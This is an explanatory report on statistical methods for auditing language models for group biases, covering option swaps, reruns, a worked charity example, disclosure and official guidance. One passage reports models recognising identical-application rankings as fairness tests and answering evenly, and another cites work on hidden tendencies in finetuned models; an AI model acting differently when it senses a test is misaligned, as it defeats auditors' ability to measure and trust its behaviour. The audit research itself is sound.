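An audit should swap the answer options as well as rerun the questions. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) audited twelve mostly small models used for quick decisions, collecting 1.6 million answers. Reruns changed only 0.52% of the answers to multiple-choice questions about social groups. Swapping two options changed from 0% to 72.6% of answers, depending on the model and the type of question. The least stable model, Qwen3.5 0.8B, changed at most 4.2% of its answers on reruns, so it would have looked fairly reliable without the swap. Adding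 the swap only doubles the number of questions.

A questionnaire can also miss a bias. In the same audit, Typesafe's JEV answered "can't tell" to 99.5% of the questions that had no right answer, which gave it a bias score near zero. But JEV also reports a probability for each option, and the rest of the probability tended to go to the stereotyped answer. Asked who spoke proper English, it gave 64% to "can't tell", 36% to the judge and nothing to the line cook. This bias could appear in a product that doesn't offer "can't tell", so an auditor should also put a few unflagged categories through the final test.

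### Fixing the rule in advance

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) set its verdict rule before the data came in. The rule was used to check whether 13 test models really showed the hidden tendencies described in their documentation. To pass, a model had to show its tendency in more than 50% of replies to prompts meant to trigger it, and the lower end of the 95% interval for its difference from the ordinary Qwen3 14B had to exceed 20 percentage points. Only seven models passed, so even a documented tendency may not show in behaviour. A rule for slight biases would need much lower thresholds, but it could also combine a minimum size with a comparison to a control.

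The rule can be stricter for some purposes than for others. *CONFIRM* (2026), a system for checking claims from brain imaging, has a light standard for screening many claims and a full standard with five checks for confirming them. Researchers choose the standard before they see the results. The system stores the outcome of every check, so a sceptical reader can apply the full standard later without rerunning anything.

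Any verdict depends partly on judgment. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) ends its audit by recording a decision on whether a pattern is part of what the researchers meant to measure, so that readers can dispute that decision.

### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a charity uses a small model to choose which of two emergency grant requests a caseworker reads first, and which of two clients to feature in a newsletter. An auditor tests the model on 40 pairs of nationalities, religions and occupations by asking it which of two people should get help. The figures are invented.

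The auditor first treats all 40 tests as one family, controls the false discovery rate at 5%, and decides that a lean of less than three percentage points is too small to matter. Rerunning 200 questions changes the model's pick 10% of the time, while swapping the order of the options changes it 25% of the time. Order therefore has an effect beyond noise, so the auditor asks every question in both orders. Replacing "prefer" with "choose" makes little difference.

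The main run has 200 questions for each pair, or 16,000 answers in all, and a standard error of about three points. It produces the p-values from the earlier example, and three of them pass the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The auditor then writes 800 new questions for each of those three pairs, half in the original wording and half spread over ten new wordings. Several of the new wordings state what happens to the person the model doesn't choose.

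The auditor needs to partly disguise the test of the charity's tasks. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank identical applications under different names, the models ranked them equal every time and described the request as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They did the same when only a hobby differed. When the applications varied in quality, the models described the request that way only 2% of the time. The auditor therefore writes 2,000 pairs of requests that differ in many details, and assigns each request to each group equally often.

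| How often the model picks the first group | Portuguese over Spanish | Buddhist over Hindu | Teacher over farm worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 60.6% (p = 0.0004) | 59.3% (p = 0.0019) | 58.9% (p = 0.0031) |
| Fresh questions, original wording | 60.2% | 58.8% | 58.1% |
| Fresh questions, ten new wordings | 50.8% | 58.0% | 57.5% |
| Which grant request to read first | Not tested | 50.6% | 54.0% |
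| Whom to feature in the newsletter | Not tested | 49.5% | 55.1% |

The 95% intervals are about ±5 points for the new wordings and about ±2 points for the charity's tasks.

The nationality result had the smallest p-value, but it is an artifact of the wording. It reappeared on fresh questions in the original wording, so chance is a poor explanation, but it disappeared in the new wordings. Without the fresh questions in the original wording, the auditor couldn't have told an artifact from a false positive. The auditor could defensibly write, "Our original wording led the model to pick the Portuguese person 60% of the time, but across ten other wordings the figure was 51% (46% to 56%), so we report no preference." The auditor can't claim that the model treats the two nationalities equally, because the interval is consistent with a preference of up to six points.

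The religious preference holds across wordings but not across tasks. The auditor could write: "When asked directly whom to help, the model picks the Buddhist over the Hindu 58% of the time (53% to 63%). In the charity's two tasks, any such preference is smaller than three percentage points." The auditor can make the second claim because the 90% intervals for both tasks lie between 47% and 53%.

The preference for teachers appears in all three settings: "When the model chooses which of two grant requests a caseworker reads first, it favours teachers over farm workers 54% to 46% (interval for teachers 52% to 56%). The same lean appears in direct questions and newsletter choices." This does not show whose life the model values more. It is still a serious finding for the charity, because over 100,000 such choices teachers would come first about 4,000 more times than under an even split. Calling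 the preference unfair requires a judgment that occupation shouldn't affect who gets help first, and the auditor should state that judgment.

The whole audit takes about 37,000 answers, which would cost roughly $30 at GPT-6 Luna's prices.

### Acting before the answer is certain

A maker or customer often has to act before an audit is complete. Let P be the probability that the bias is real, C_false the cost of acting on a false alarm and C_miss the cost of ignoring a real bias. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − P) × C_false, and doing nothing has an expected cost of P × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

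P > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. If they are equally bad, it is 50%, and if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, it is 90%.

P depends partly on how common real biases are, so it is not simply one minus the p-value. In the earlier example with four real preferences among 40 categories, a significant result had a 64% chance of reflecting a real preference before correction, and about 98% once fresh questions confirmed it. After a non-significant result in the first test, the chance of a real preference was only about 2%. But if 40% of the categories had a real preference, a non-significant result would still leave a 12% chance of a bias, above the 10% threshold. A non-significant result from a weak test may therefore not be enough to justify taking no action.

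These figures account only for chance. An artifact of the question wording would pass both tests if the new questions reused that wording, so P also has to account for the possibility that the model doesn't show the lean in its deployed task.

The threshold for acting on a finding also depends on the action. Asking the model with the options in both orders and sending disagreements to a person costs little and is easy to reverse, so a modest probability that the finding is real can justify it. Retraining costs more and may introduce new biases. A false public accusation can do lasting damage, so making one requires stronger evidence than privately requesting more tests.

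More testing is often the best choice. Suppose P is 64%, a needless retraining would cost $50,000 and a miss would cost $450,000. Retraining at once has an expected cost of 0.36 × $50,000 = $18,000, so an immediate, conclusive test would be worth up to that much. If the test takes weeks, the charity can add the cheap safeguard while it waits.

### Who should carry the burden of proof

The best argument for makers is that a critic can always find some apparent bias. A critic can compare thousands of groups in dozens of wordings and publish the worst result, and only the critic knows how many comparisons showed no difference. No maker can prove that its model is fair to every group in every wording. The test's design may also affect the results more than bias does. In Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, the advantage of being listed first was about twice the largest group effect, though the difference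 between the two was within the margin of error.

A false alarm can also be expensive for a vendor. Under the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), US agencies should write contracts that they can end if a vendor refuses to correct a violation of the government's neutrality rules. A vendor accused because of noise would have no violation to correct and might lose its contract anyway.

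The best argument against making affected users prove bias is that they can't produce the evidence. A rejected applicant sees one decision, can't rerun the model and usually doesn't know which model made it. The maker and the company using the model have the logs, the instructions and the version history. If the applicant has to prove the bias, most biases will never be found.

Even a technically sound audit can miss what matters to these users. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) describe a US health-care algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting their future costs. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on others with comparable illnesses, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. A closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of those chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%. Reruns and rewordings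 wouldn't have revealed this, because the algorithm accurately predicted costs, which were the wrong target. Ragnedda and Ruiu therefore want auditors to ask who chose the system's goal, who bears its errors and who can contest its decisions.

It is probably fairest for the burden of proof to shift as evidence accumulates. An outsider who alleges a bias should show that it reappears on fresh questions, in both orders and in several wordings. After that, the maker or the company using the model should have to show that the bias doesn't affect real decisions, because they can test this much more easily than anyone else. Someone who claims that a model is fair should have to show that any bias is below a stated margin. Anyone who says an audit is still valid after the provider may have changed the model should also have to prove it, as Facchini argues.

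### When an artifact still needs fixing

The nationality artifact would harm Spanish clients if the charity's software used the auditor's original wording, because that wording produces the 60% lean towards Portuguese clients. The remedy would be to rewrite the prompt, because retraining the model to value Spaniards more could create a bias in every other wording.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues found an extreme example when they asked Qwen3.5 9B whether the first of two sentences was more stereotypical than the second. It said yes almost every time, so it identified the stereotype 100% of the time when the stereotype came first and 0.5% when it came second. Software that asks the question in only one order would get a useless answer.

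Option names can have a similar effect. A small model called Laya still chose the same answer 91% of the time when the researchers swapped the letters attached to the answers, but only 78% of the time when they labelled the answers "poor", "rich" and "unknown" instead. A developer could cause such a change just by choosing more readable names.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues recommend that buyers require models whose answers don't depend on option order. This is technically possible, since a small model called Von never changed its multiple-choice answers when the options swapped places. But its result on the yes-or-no question about stereotypes still moved by 15 percentage points, so a contract should cover each type of question the buyer will use.

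### What the report must disclose

| What to disclose | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Model name requested, model name returned, host and dates | The same name may later lead to a different model |
| Reasoning mode, temperature and other settings | A setting can change or reverse a result |
| Exact prompts, including option order and labels | Others can repeat the test and look for artifacts |
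| Raw counts for each order and wording | Readers can recalculate the result or use a stricter correction |
| Every test planned, run or dropped | A correction is only valid if it covers the whole family |
| Changes of plan and failed runs | Readers can judge whether the results influenced the method |

The reasoning mode is easy to leave out of an audit report, but it can change the result. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3.5 9B no longer answered yes to everything. It identified the stereotypical sentence 35% of the time when that sentence came first and 94% when it came second, so the order effect reversed. *Frontier Lag* (2026) proposes that journals reject papers without review if they don't name the exact model version and, where relevant, the reasoning mode. It estimates that its core requirements would add about two sentences to a typical paper.

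Auditors who save their prompts can use them to settle disputes later. When GPT-4.1 gave different results a year apart, Facchini could rule out a change of prompt because the two prompt files were identical byte for byte. Facchini also advises recording more than one outcome. Between DeepSeek's older and newer models, the advantage of founders from elite universities in the amount invested fell from about €30,000 to €9,000 among those who were funded, but the gap in who got funding at all grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. Auditors who looked only at the amounts would have reported an improvement.

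Failed tests belong in the report because they affect how much the successful ones mean. *From Subjective Judgments to Auditable Standards* (2026) used AI models to assess websites. It withheld scores when the models' answers were stable but failed other checks, and it kept the records of those runs. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) logged 147 amendments to its plan. That many changes could make a reader suspicious, but leaving them out would be worse because nobody could assess them.

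Disclosure alone still requires readers to trust the maker or auditor. The strictest level in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) requires an outsider to confirm that the code produces the reported results and that the plan is dated before data collection.

### What official guidance covers

Official guidance now supports several of these steps, but it mostly covers measuring what models can do. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft on automated tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary and voluntary. ExecutiveGov reports that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and advises against drawing conclusions beyond what the test covered. In a related NIST publication, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey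 and colleagues (2026) use statistical models to separate the sources of variation in test scores and estimate how hard each question is.

The most detailed advice on repeating trials is in *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK, the EU and Japan. *Best Practice* recommends running several trials per question, doing small runs before large ones, and using separate questions for developing a test and for the final result. But it explicitly excludes tests of how models tend to behave, which would include preference audits, and it doesn't cover how to interpret results.

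Rules for buyers and employers are less specific about statistics. The Office of Management and Budget lets agencies ask vendors for the results and methods of their bias tests, but it sets no minimum number of repeat runs and doesn't require error margins. An agency could therefore receive a bias score from a single run and be unable to tell whether a second run would produce a similar score.

There is also little guidance on when to repeat an audit. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2*, a public response to the NIST draft, objects that the draft doesn't specify how often to retest or what should trigger a new test. New York City requires independent bias audits of certain hiring tools and accepts each result for up to a year. Facchini proposes repeating an audit after a retirement notice, a redirect to another model or a change in the model's technical fingerprint.
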